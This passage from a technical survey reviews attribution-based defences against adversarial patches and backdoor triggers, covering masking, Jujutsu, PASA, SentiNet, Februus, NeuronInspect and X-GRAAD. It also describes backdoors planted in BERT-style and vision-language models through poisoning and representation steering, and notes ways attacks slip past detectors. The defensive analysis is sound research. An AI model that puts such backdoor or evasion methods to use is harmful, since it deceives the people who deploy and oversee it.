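Clean inputs vary widely, which makes it harder to detect an attack by applying one threshold to every input's attribution map. A detector can instead change the input, run the classifier again and measure the response. Comparing each input with itself removes some of the natural variation between inputs.

Masking can help with the spam filter from the first section, where a rule that looked for attribution concentrated on one feature flagged the innocent note and missed the message with the trigger. The detector could instead remove the feature that contributed most to each message's label and recalculate the score.

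| | Clean spam | Spam with trigger | Note from a known sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 4 (spam) | −2 (legitimate) | −2 (legitimate) |
| Feature removed | Links | Nonsense word | Known sender |
| New score | 1 (spam) | 4 (spam) | −1 (legitimate) |

Only the attacked message's label changes. The note's label also depends on a single feature, but the filter classifies an empty message as legitimate, so removing that feature does not change the label.

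### Masking the highest-ranked pixels

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied this test to images. Their hypothesis was that an adversarial image owes its wrong label to a small number of pixels with high attribution. The method ranks the pixels by Integrated Gradients and keeps only those with positive scores, which support the current label. It then blacks out a small fraction of them from the top of the ranking, checks the label, and increases the fraction until the label changes. Write $M_\delta$ for the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranked pixels and $x_{\setminus M_\delta}$ for the image with those pixels set to the baseline. The result is

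$$\rho(x) = \min\{\delta : F(x_{\setminus M_\delta}) \neq F(x)\}.$$

A low $\rho(x)$ means the label depends on very few pixels, and the detector flags the image if $\rho(x)$ is below a chosen limit.

The table gives the share of images whose label changed at one masking level for each dataset. The figures for clean images are the false positive rates.

| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
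|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| Fast gradient sign | 72% | 71–76% |
| Projected gradient descent | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 97% |
| Banana patch | not tested | 99.7% |
| Toaster patch | not tested | 98.1% |
| Baseball patch | not tested | 99.2% |

The effect is strongest for the patches, which an attacker could print and stick on an object. The banana and toaster patches covered a quarter of the image, and the baseball patch measured 50 × 50 pixels. They fooled the classifier on 347, 376 and 747 of 1,000 images respectively, and masking changed the label on all but 1, 7 and 6 of those. A patch has to override the rest of the picture from a limited area, so most of the high-attribution pixels lie inside it. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, describes the same dense clusters and notes that without an attack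 the whole image affects the output. When Jha and colleagues varied the size of the patch from 25% to 40% of the image, the smaller patches, which fit on more surfaces, were easier to detect.

This method has far too high a false positive rate to use on its own. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels changes the label of 18% of clean ImageNet pictures.

The results for the other attacks also don't establish that their attributions are concentrated. Masking changes the label when it removes more support than the winning class's lead over the runner-up. DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary, where that lead is tiny, so masking a few pixels could undo the attack even if the attribution were spread evenly. This would fit the wide spread of attributions that Yang and colleagues found with ML-LOO. The small lead can't be the whole explanation, because the Carlini–Wagner attack also tends to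 stop near the boundary but was the hardest to detect on MNIST. Masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels would have shown how much ranking pixels by attribution contributes, but Jha and colleagues don't report this test.

A defender doesn't need the ranking to detect patches. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) covers one region of the image after another with a grey rectangle and examines the resulting predictions. If the rectangle is larger than the patch, it hides the patch completely at several positions, and the classifier should predict the correct label at all of them. With an explanation to indicate where to look, the defender can skip most of these runs.

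*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses random masks to calculate the attributions themselves. With its default settings on text, it drops 80% of the features in each of 10,000 repetitions. This lets it certify a minimum rate at which the words an attacker altered will appear among those reported as important. The certified rate falls as the attacker alters more words. The guarantee covers finding the altered words, not deciding whether anyone altered the text.

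### Telling a patch from an important object

Clean images produce many false alarms because they have important regions too. For example, covering the bird in an image of a bird will often change the label. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) addresses this by adding a second test that moves the suspicious region into another image.

The detector first uses SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. It blurs the result so that one stray pixel cannot dominate, then draws a box around the highest point, covering about 20% of the image. It pastes the boxed region into two clean images that the attacker has not seen, over the area that matters least to each one's prediction. If the classifier gives both images the same label as the original, the detector flags the original. A universal patch, which is built to work on any image, should change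 both labels in this way, but part of a face or a landscape usually will not.

On four image datasets, with patches covering 5% to 7% of the picture, this method caught an average of 95.9% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 3.3%. The remaining false alarms occurred mostly when the box held a whole object, such as a small bird, which the classifier still recognised in its new setting. To remove them, Chen and colleagues mask the box in the flagged image, fill the gap with a generative network, and withdraw the alarm if the label stays the same. This reduces the false positive rate to 0.71% without lowering the detection rate. In over 99.9% of attacked images, masking three quarters of the box was enough to stop the classifier from giving the attacker's chosen label.

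Performance was weaker for the smallest patch on a dataset of celebrity faces, where the first stage caught only 69%. The design also depends on the patch being universal. A patch made for one photograph need not work on others, so transplanting it might reveal nothing.

### Measuring the response to noise

Most digital attacks change every pixel a little, which leaves no obvious region to mask. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add random noise to the whole image instead. The name stands for prediction and attribution sensitivity analysis. Let $x' = x + \eta$ be the noisy copy, $Z(x)$ the list of raw class scores, or logits, and $\mathrm{IG}(x)$ the Integrated Gradients map. The detector calculates two statistics:

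$$\delta_1 = \|Z(x') - Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \|\mathrm{IG}(x') - \mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1 .$$

The subscript 1 on the bars means the sum of the absolute differences, so $\delta_1$ is the total absolute change in the class scores and $\delta_2$ is the total absolute change in the attributions.

For each dataset, Bhusal and colleagues measured both statistics on 5,000 benign training examples and chose thresholds that flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of a separate benign set. Setting the thresholds therefore requires no adversarial examples, but choosing the noise level does, because they tried several levels on a validation set that included attacks. They describe the decision rule in two incompatible ways. One flags an input if either statistic fails its threshold, and the other only if both do. If each threshold flags 1% of benign inputs, the first rule could flag up to 2% of them.

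The method depends on the classifier being nonlinear. The spam filter is linear, so adding $\eta$ to the features of any message changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$ and the attributions by a total of $\sum_i |w_i\eta_i|$. These changes would be the same for all three messages, although masking separated them.

For a network with one layer and a nonlinear output, Bhusal and colleagues derive an approximate relation between the statistics:

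$$\delta_2 \approx |F(x') - F(x)| \cdot \frac{\sum_i |w_i\eta_i|}{\left|\sum_i w_i\eta_i\right|}.$$

Here $F$ is the network's output score. The fraction depends only on the weights and the noise, so in such a network the change in attributions would add no information beyond the change in output. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) raises the related problem that measures of attribution sensitivity are also affected by how robust the model is.

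In deep networks, the two statistics do diverge. Against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the logits alone gave an AUROC between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the attack's strength, while the attributions alone gave 0.88 to 0.98. On ImageNet with a ResNet, the logits did better, with 0.78 to 0.83 compared with 0.13 to 0.23 for the attributions, and combining the two gave 0.97 or more. The explanation therefore adds information to the prediction, but neither statistic is reliable alone.

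### How PASA compares with earlier detectors

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a network traffic dataset. They compared it with four detectors that also set their thresholds using benign data. Feature Squeezing filters the image and checks whether the prediction changes. MagNet measures how well an autoencoder rebuilds the image. TWS ("turning a weakness into a strength") adds noise and compares the class probabilities. U-LOO is the simple spread threshold from ML-LOO, applied here to Integrated Gradients attributions. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all attacks on the image datasets.

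| Dataset and network | Best earlier detector | PASA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.94 (MagNet) | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.79 (MagNet) | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.79 (MagNet) | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.77 (MagNet) | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.48 (TWS) | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.47 (U-LOO) | 0.79 |

The paper reports average gains of 14% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet. Both appear to be percentage-point improvements in AUROC over the best earlier detector. The ImageNet figure matches the average over both networks, but the CIFAR-10 figure matches the ResNet alone, and including the VGG would roughly halve it. On ImageNet, every earlier detector scored below chance on average, so much of the 35-point gain is due to their poor performance. MagNet's designers had never tested it on ImageNet, and Bhusal and colleagues used the architecture meant for CIFAR-10.

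The averages also include some very strong attacks. The perturbation bounds ranged from 8 to 64 brightness levels out of 255, and a change of 64 levels is easy to see. At 8 levels, on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, PASA caught 23% of fast gradient sign attacks, 13% of projected gradient descent attacks and 3% of basic iterative method attacks. At 64 levels, it caught all the fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent attacks.

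On ImageNet, with the ResNet and a bound of 8 levels, PASA's AUROC was 0.97 for projected gradient descent and 0.37 for the basic iterative method. This gap is hard to explain because the two algorithms are nearly the same, except that projected gradient descent began from a random perturbation and took 40 steps instead of 10. If PASA detected a general property of adversarial images, it should perform similarly on both. The random start may leave traces that affect the response to further noise.

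On the network traffic data, PASA scored between 0.97 and 0.99 and U-LOO between 0.63 and 0.76. But Bhusal and colleagues altered the recorded features directly, and they acknowledge that the altered features might not correspond to traffic anyone could send. They also say that PASA does not work directly on patch attacks, the kind that masking detects best. PASA's AUROC was 0.59 against projected gradient descent bounded by straight-line distance, but those perturbations were on average about 34 times smaller than the ones it detected well.

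### Which images react more to noise

Adversarial images reacted more strongly to noise than benign ones on MNIST, but less strongly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Bhusal and colleagues attribute the reversal to where the images lie in the space of possible inputs. Digits occupy a small, well-defined region, so a clean digit stays recognisable under slight noise, while an adversarial one drifts out of the region and its scores change a lot. Clean photographs tend to lie near decision boundaries, where noise has a large effect. Adversarial photographs lie outside the area covered by the training data, where more noise makes little difference. A two-dimensional projection of the networks' internal features supports this account. The clean and adversarial digits overlapped, while most of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images fell outside the region occupied by the clean ones.

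The strength of the noise may matter as much as the data. Relative to the range of pixel values, the noise was 30 times stronger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Suppose the winning class has a raw score of 12 on a clean image and 6 on an adversarial one. Slight noise might lower these to 11.9 and 5.5, so the adversarial score falls more. Noise heavy enough to reduce both to 3 would lower the clean score by 9 and the adversarial score by only 3. The same pair of images would give opposite results at the two noise levels. Testing both datasets over the same range of noise could show whether the data or the noise level explains the difference between them.

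The direction also varies with the attack. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a statistic separates the images but ranks them the wrong way round. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, the logits scored 0.77 or more against the fast gradient sign method but as little as 0.08 against projected gradient descent. TWS is based on the assumption that natural images withstand noise better than adversarial ones. Its scores on that network followed the same pattern, at 0.72 to 0.83 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.14 against projected gradient descent.

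As with the spread of attributions, a threshold chosen for one system cannot simply be reused on another. A rule from MNIST that flags large reactions would tend to flag the clean images on CIFAR-10 and pass the attacked ones. Recalibrating on clean data from the new system would restore the intended false positive rate, but it would not show whether attacks fall above or below the threshold. The defender could find out by generating attacks, but the next attacker might use one that behaves differently. The defender could instead flag both unusually small and unusually large reactions. With 5,000 clean images and a false positive rate of 1%, this would flag the 25 images with the smallest reactions and the 25 with the largest. It would catch fewer attacks than a one-sided threshold on the correct side, but it would avoid the near-total failure of one on the wrong side.

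### Comparing the explanation with the label

A detector can also check whether the explanation agrees with the label. In *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017) observed that people can still recognize what an adversarial image shows, and reasoned that an explanation might likewise keep the features of the true class after the classifier's label has changed.

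One detection system uses three networks. The first is an ordinary classifier that labels the image. The second, a latent attention network, has learned which pixels raise the classifier's error when replaced with noise, and it produces a mask of the pixels that matter most. The third receives only the mask and predicts the class from it. If its prediction differs from the classifier's label, the system reports an attack.

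On CIFAR-10, the masks were stable. The third network gave the same answer before and after the attack for 86% of fast gradient sign images, 88% of JSMA images and 99.7% of Carlini–Wagner images. This seems to contradict the other studies, in which attacks changed the attribution map. The masks probably stayed stable because they come from a separate network, which the attacks did not target. A mask shows which pixels usually matter in that kind of picture, while Integrated Gradients follows the classifier's own response to the altered image. The mask therefore probably explains the classifier's mistake poorly, which may be why it is useful here.

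Detection itself was much less successful. Nguyen and colleagues also tested attacks made against a second classifier, similar to a VGG.

| Attack | AlexNet, attacks caught | AlexNet, clean images flagged | VGG-like, attacks caught | VGG-like, clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 88% | 39% | 84% | 34% |
| JSMA | 96% | 39% | 85% | 35% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 86% | 39% | 92% | 25% |

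The catch rates alone are weak evidence that the method detects attacks well. With ten classes, a network that guessed at random would disagree with the classifier 90% of the time, so it would flag 90% of attacks and 90% of clean images. The method raised false alarms because its third network identified the class from a clean mask only 60% of the time, while the classifier was right on 82% of clean images.

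After Nguyen and colleagues discarded the 40% of test images with misclassified masks, the system caught every attack and raised no false alarms. A deployed system could not discard these images, because identifying them requires knowing the true class. The perfect score is also nearly guaranteed, because the third network will disagree with every wrong label if it classifies every remaining clean image correctly and the attack does not change its output. The experiment shows that better masks would help, but not whether an ordinary second classifier given the image itself would have worked as well.

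A robot can check its camera image against its joint sensors, whose readings an attacker cannot alter by changing the picture. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) does this for models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, rather than for classifiers. The system uses the joint readings to work out where the robot's arm should appear in the image, then compares that with the position indicated by the model's visual features. A large mismatch raises an alarm. The system uses attribution only after an alarm, to trace the mismatch to individual image regions. It then masks the highest-ranked regions step by step until the mismatch falls below the threshold, but leaves the region where the arm should be unmasked, even though it also has high attribution.

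In a test with a real robot told to put a toy duck in a bowl, a printed patch cut successes from 19 of 20 attempts to 5 of 20. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked attempts, and the robot completed 16 of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could still evade the defence by changing how the model perceives the duck or the bowl without affecting how it perceives the arm.

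## Finding backdoor triggers in live inputs and trained models

A backdoor trigger usually dominates the prediction, like the adversarial patches that masking detects best. A defender can therefore look for triggers in live inputs in much the same way, and can also examine the trained model for the response the attacker built into it.

### Pasting a suspect region onto other images

*Jujutsu*, described above, moves a suspicious region into two clean images to see whether the classifier gives them the source image's label. Three years earlier, *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) used a more elaborate version of this test that covers backdoor triggers as well as patches.

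SentiNet starts with a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps every point that scores at least 15% of the map's maximum. This region may be too large. For example, if the model misidentifies someone with a trigger on their face, the region may include the face as well as the trigger. SentiNet therefore divides the image into segments, runs the model on each, and picks the two classes with the highest confidence, excluding the original prediction. It then makes a Grad-CAM region for each of these classes and subtracts both from the original region, which should remove the face and leave the trigger.

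The detector then pastes the suspect region $r$ onto a set $Z$ of clean images, 100 in the experiments, and counts how many of them receive the suspect label $y$. It also pastes on a patch of random noise $n$ with the same shape and averages the model's confidence $c$ in whatever it then predicts:

$$\text{fooled} = \sum_{z\in Z}\mathbf{1}\big[F(z\oplus r)=y\big], \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z} c(z\oplus n).$$

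Here $z\oplus r$ means the image $z$ with $r$ pasted over it. The noise is needed because a large region can change the label just by covering the object underneath. The table shows three invented cases.

| Suspect region | Images fooled, of 100 | Confidence with noise instead |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger sticker | 96 | 0.91 |
| Small harmless detail | 4 | 0.92 |
| Large harmless face | 70 | 0.35 |

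Only the sticker scores high on both measures. It changes nearly every label, yet noise of the same size leaves the model confident, so the sticker's content must be causing the changes. Without using any examples of attacks, SentiNet fits a curve along the outer edge of the points that clean images produce. It flags an input that lies too far outside the curve.

Chou and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of attack. The first was a backdoor that an attacker added to a face recogniser after training by adjusting its weights. The second was a backdoor in a road-sign detector that was trained on poisoned data to classify a stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign. The third was an adversarial patch that made an ordinary ImageNet classifier label images as a toaster. The detection rates include only the attacks that fooled the model.

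| Attack | Successful attacks | Detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger on faces | 368 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower on stop signs | 134 | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Toaster patch | 338 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two toaster patches | 369 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch, on video | 541 frames | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The weakest result is for the only backdoor that came from poisoned training data. Chou and colleagues blame the coarse heatmap. The layer that Grad-CAM used in the road-sign detector has a 12 × 12 grid, compared with 16 × 16 in the face recogniser, so the suspect region was more likely to include parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger. The 541 video frames all show the same banana and the same patch, so the video result is less certain than the number of frames might suggest. But when the input is video, a system can combine frames, and a majority vote over every ten frames classified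 the whole clean video correctly and rejected the attacked one.

The toaster patches covered about a quarter of the image, so the method can handle quite large triggers. But Chou and colleagues found that patches covering more than 35% of the image could pass as clean if the attacker made them partly transparent, and still fool the model 90% of the time. A region that large covers so much of the test images that the noise also lowers the model's confidence, as with the harmless face in the table.

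### Removing the region and filling the gap

A self-driving car that detects a trigger on a road sign still has to classify the sign correctly. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore repairs every input without first deciding whether it has been attacked. It makes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, covers the most influential region with a plain box, and uses a generative network to fill in what was probably behind it. The original model then classifies the repaired image.

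The repair matters because leaving the box in place can reduce accuracy by up to 10%. The generative network learns from clean images with grey boxes at random positions, so it needs no labels and no examples of the trigger. During training, two other networks learn to distinguish its output from real images. One evaluates the whole image and the other only the filled region, so the patch has to look realistic on its own and fit its surroundings.

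The defender must decide how much of the image to cut out. Doan and colleagues set the size once for each dataset, choosing the largest region that kept the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces, with triggers such as a flower, a Post-it note and a facial tattoo. Every trigger worked 100% of the time before the repair.

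| Dataset | Attack success after repair | Accuracy on triggered images after repair | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German signs | 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian signs | 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

On both sets of traffic signs, the repair raises the number of errors on clean images by about half, though Doan and colleagues describe the effect as small. On the German signs, the error rate rises from 3.22% to 4.87%. Triggered signs fare better than clean ones, probably because the box covers the sticker and leaves most of the sign intact. On a clean sign, the most influential region is likely to be the part that distinguishes it from other signs, and the generative network has to guess what was there. Nearly all signs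 are clean, so these added errors are the ones a user would notice.

The flower on the CIFAR-10 images covered 6% of the picture, and the sticker on the Belgian signs covered 2%. To find the defense's limit, Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on the German signs. Accuracy began to decline once the note covered more than 14% of the image. When it covered a quarter, the attack still succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy had fallen to 80.61%. A large trigger can therefore lower accuracy even after its removal, because too little of the sign remains for a good reconstruction.

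Februus reduced the attack success of a trigger in several pieces to 0.32%. A partial backdoor, which responds to the trigger only on images from certain classes, was much harder to remove. Doan and colleagues built one into the face recogniser that was meant to work on 50 of its 170 people, and Februus reduced its success on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%. With a partial backdoor, the prediction depends on a combination of the trigger and the face, much like the product $x_1x_2$ in the first section, where the attribution could be divided between the two factors in several ways. If Grad-CAM attributes part of the prediction to the face, the box may miss some of the trigger.

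Partial backdoors should also weaken SentiNet's test. In the face recogniser, the trigger also worked up to 17.7% of the time on the other 120 people. It would therefore change the label of at most about 41% of a random selection of faces, rather than nearly all of them. Whether that would raise an alarm depends on the test's results for clean images.

Februus leaves the backdoor in the model, so it has to repair every input for as long as the model is in use. Each repair takes milliseconds, whereas SentiNet takes seconds to process an input.

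### How closely explanations locate a known trigger

Both defences depend on Grad-CAM highlighting the trigger. Explanations of ordinary photographs are hard to check, because nobody knows for certain which pixels the network relied on. A backdoored model avoids this problem, because the trigger caused the wrong label and its position is known. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used this fact to test seven explanation methods on 36 backdoored ImageNet classifiers.

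Half the models had a single trigger, a grey square measuring 20, 40 or 60 pixels on each side. On a standard input of 224 × 224 pixels, these squares cover 0.8%, 3.2% and 7.2% of the image. The other half had eight triggers each, with different colours, shapes or textures and a separate target class for each trigger. For every explanation, Lin and colleagues drew a box $B'$ around the highlighted area and compared it with the box $B$ around the real trigger:

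$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap B'|}{|B\cup B'|}.$$

This measure, intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap. It is quite strict. If the trigger is 40 pixels square and a box of the right size is 10 pixels too far left and 10 too high, the boxes share 900 pixels out of a combined 2,300, so the IoU is 0.39.

The second measure, the recovery rate, is closer to what a defender wants. Lin and colleagues replaced the pixels inside the detected box with those from the original, untriggered image and checked whether the model then predicted the correct label. The table averages their scores over the models with a single trigger. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a sharper gradient map, so only areas highlighted in both remain.

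| Method | Average IoU | Recovery, VGG-16 | Recovery, ResNet-50 | Recovery, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 68% | 67% | 87% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 39% | 88% | 52% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 72% | 88% | 62% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 81% | 85% | 79% |

Grad-CAM has the lowest average IoU of the four, but how much this matters depends on the network. On the ResNet with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, its IoU was 0.16, yet the correct label returned every time because the box covered the whole trigger along with a lot of background. On the VGG with a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, its IoU was 0.17, and the correct label returned only 13% of the time. Grad-CAM tended to highlight only a small area inside that trigger, and the rest of the trigger still activated the backdoor.

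According to the abstract, one method can uncover the entire trigger region. This must be LIME, which had the most reliable recovery rates, but its average IoU on individual models ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. LIME also did worse on larger triggers, with an average recovery rate of 94% for the 20-pixel squares and 67% for the 60-pixel ones. Occlusion worked better when the trigger was always in the corner than when its position varied, probably because a randomly placed trigger often fell across several of the patches that the method covers in turn.

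Lin and colleagues conclude that removing triggers with explanations is difficult, citing SentiNet and Februus as examples. This is hard to reconcile with attack success rates near zero, particularly since Februus also used Grad-CAM on VGG-type networks. The size of the region may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues drew their box around the edges of the highlighted area, while Februus removes as much of the image as it can without lowering accuracy too much, so it is more likely to remove the whole trigger. The strength of a leftover fragment can even help SentiNet, because a fragment that is enough to activate the backdoor may also be enough to change the labels of the images it is pasted onto.

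A defender who plans to cut the region out is therefore much safer with a box that is too large than with one that is too small. An analyst who wants to know what the trigger looks like needs a precise outline, and even the best methods in this test often gave only a rough one. Recovery rates would also be somewhat lower in practice, because a real defender has no untriggered original to copy the missing pixels from.

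### Screening a trained model without a trigger

A company that buys a model has no example of the trigger, but it may be able to find a backdoor without one. For the spam filter in the first section, the plain gradient shows the suspicious weight on the nonsense word even when a message doesn't contain that word.

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) applied this idea to image classifiers. It takes a clean image and computes the gradient of every class score, not only the highest, passing back only positive values. This gives one heatmap per class, showing where a change to the image would raise that class's score. For most classes, the heatmap should vary with the image. But the network has learned to predict the attacker's chosen class whenever a certain mark appears in a certain place, so the heatmap for that class should highlight that place on every image.

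Three measures turn this expectation into numbers. For a heatmap $M$,

$$f_{\text{sparse}} = \|M\|_1, \qquad f_{\text{smooth}} = \|M * L\|_1, \qquad f_{\text{persist}} = \big\|T(M_1)\oplus\dots\oplus T(M_k)\big\|_1 .$$

The first adds up the heatmap, so it is low if only a small area is highlighted. The second applies a Laplacian filter $L$, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so it is low if the highlighted pixels form a smooth patch. For the third, $T$ turns the heatmaps of $k$ different images into black and white, and the symbol $\oplus$ now stands for "exclusive or". With two images, the result is the number of pixels highlighted in one map but not the other. With three, identical maps would appear to disagree at every highlighted pixel, because exclusive or records whether an odd number of maps highlight it. An even number of images avoids this.

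The detector adds the three measures with fixed weights, which gives each class a score $s$, and looks for a class whose score is unusually low. Its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{\text{MAD}},$$

where the MAD is again the median distance from the median. An index above 2 on the low side raises the alarm. Suppose seven classes score 51, 48, 55, 50, 46, 53 and 34. The median is 50 and the MAD is 3, so the last class has an index of 16/3, or about 5.3, and the detector flags it. The next lowest class has an index of only 1.3.

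On MNIST, Huang and colleagues planted triggers measuring one to four pixels per side, all targeting the digit 5. The index ranged from 3.64 for a single pixel to 6.67, compared with 1.77 for a clean model. The detector identified the target class every time.

The NeuronInspect experiments on German traffic signs used 20 backdoored models with the same target class, one for each combination of two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes. They compared NeuronInspect with Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign any image to that class.

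| Trigger size, pixels | Neural Cleanse, index | NeuronInspect, index |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| 6 × 6 | 2.43–2.82 | 3.04–3.21 |
| 8 × 8 | 2.59–2.97 | 3.75–4.03 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.11–2.88 | 3.79–4.02 |
| 12 × 12 | 1.77–2.44 | 3.67–3.80 |
| 14 × 14 | 1.42–1.89 | 3.54–3.66 |

NeuronInspect identified only the target class in all 20 models. Neural Cleanse did so in 11 and missed all of the largest triggers, which cover about a fifth of the image if the images were the usual 32 × 32 pixels. NeuronInspect was also about ten times faster because it does not search for a trigger pattern.

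Persistence seems to provide most of the signal. On one of the traffic-sign models, persistence alone gave the target class an index of 2.9 but also flagged two classes that the backdoor did not target. Sparseness and smoothness each missed the backdoor when used alone, with indices of 1.73 and 1.36. Adding both to persistence removed the false alarms and raised the target class's index to 4.03.

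These results provide very little evidence about how often the method would flag a clean model as backdoored. Huang and colleagues report only one clean model for each dataset, and the MNIST model came fairly close to the threshold. They also weighted the measures differently for the two datasets, and they give no procedure for choosing the weights. For the traffic signs, persistence counted ten times as much as the other two measures. A buyer checking an unfamiliar model would have to choose the weights without knowing whether it had a backdoor.

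Finding the target class doesn't remove the backdoor. A buyer can reject the model, and the next section describes how a company that trained its own can find the poisoned examples.

### Trigger words in text

In text, the equivalent of a sticker is a rare word or a meaningless string such as "cf". In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) look for such triggers with X-GRAAD, which combines two signals from a transformer language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, each token has a set of attention weights that sum to one and determine how much information it takes from each token in the text.

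Write $\bar a_{jk}$ for the attention that token $j$ gives to token $k$, averaged over all layers and attention heads, and $e_k$ for the list of numbers that represents token $k$ inside the model. With $\ell$ as the score of the predicted class, each token has an attention total $a_k$ and a gradient size $g_k$:

$$a_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \bar a_{jk}, \qquad g_k = \left\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_k}\right\|_2 .$$

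The token's suspicion score is

$$s_k = (a_k - \bar a)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar g$ are averages over the text. Because $n$ tokens give out $n$ units of attention between them, $\bar a$ is always exactly 1. A token therefore gets a high score only if it receives more than its share of attention and the prediction is also sensitive to it. The highest token score is the score of the whole text.

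Suppose the five tokens of "great film cf really enjoyable" receive 0.7, 0.8, 2.3, 0.5 and 0.7 units of attention, and their gradients have sizes 0.5, 0.5, 3.0, 0.4 and 0.6. Both sets of values average 1. Then "cf" scores (2.3 − 1) × 3.0 = 3.9, while the other tokens score slightly below zero.

If the text's score is above a threshold, X-GRAAD changes one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens and classifies the text again. The misspelling stops a trigger from matching the one the model has learned. If the text is clean, misspelling an ordinary word usually does little harm. Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean text for BERT and DistilBERT and at the 65th percentile for ALBERT, so the method alters about 5% of clean texts for the first two models and 35% for the third.

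They tested three ways of planting the backdoor. BadNets only poisons the training data, RIPPLES also adjusts the training so that the backdoor better survives later fine-tuning, and LWS learns which words to substitute. The table compares the results on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, with those of ONION, an earlier defence that deletes words to which a language model assigns low probability.

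| Model and attack | ONION, attack success | ONION, clean accuracy | X-GRAAD, attack success | X-GRAAD, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNets | 14.2% | 93.1% | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| BERT, RIPPLES | 12.2% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 90.7% |
| BERT, LWS | 15.3% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| DistilBERT, BadNets | 15.8% | 90.6% | 2.4% | 90.0% |
| DistilBERT, RIPPLES | 16.2% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| DistilBERT, LWS | 20.5% | 90.8% | 2.7% | 90.2% |
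| ALBERT, BadNets | 12.8% | 91.9% | 0.2% | 91.8% |
| ALBERT, RIPPLES | 15.5% | 91.9% | 1.3% | 90.3% |
| ALBERT, LWS | 15.1% | 92.4% | 20.1% | 81.5% |

In eight of the nine cases, X-GRAAD stops nearly every attack, and its accuracy is at most two percentage points lower than ONION's. The exception is LWS on ALBERT, where ONION stops more attacks and is more accurate. On longer film reviews, the highest attack success rate was 9.0%. In a separate test on news articles, attention and gradients worked better together than either did alone. Bhusal and colleagues' warning that attention weights are poor explanations may matter less here, since the method only has to find the one token that stands out.

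A backdoor can be written into a model's code instead of coming from training data. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) studied such backdoors in models that process both images and text. When the trigger word appears, the code adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state at one layer, which steers the model toward the attacker's goal.

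Their detector looks for this jump. It measures how similar the model's internal state is from each layer to the next and learns the usual pattern from clean inputs. On BLIP, used here to search for images, it caught 92.4% of 1,500 steered inputs at a false positive rate of 9.93%. On Qwen3-VL, which answered questions about images, it caught all 500 at a false positive rate of 2.6%. Detection uses no explanation. After an alert, Briglia and colleagues propose using attribution to identify the word that contributed most to the anomaly, which would give the analyst a candidate trigger. The robot defence described earlier also detects first and explains afterwards.

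### Triggers with no region to cut out

Most of these methods assume a compact trigger. The usual formula for stamping a pattern $p$ onto an image shows what happens without one:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p .$$

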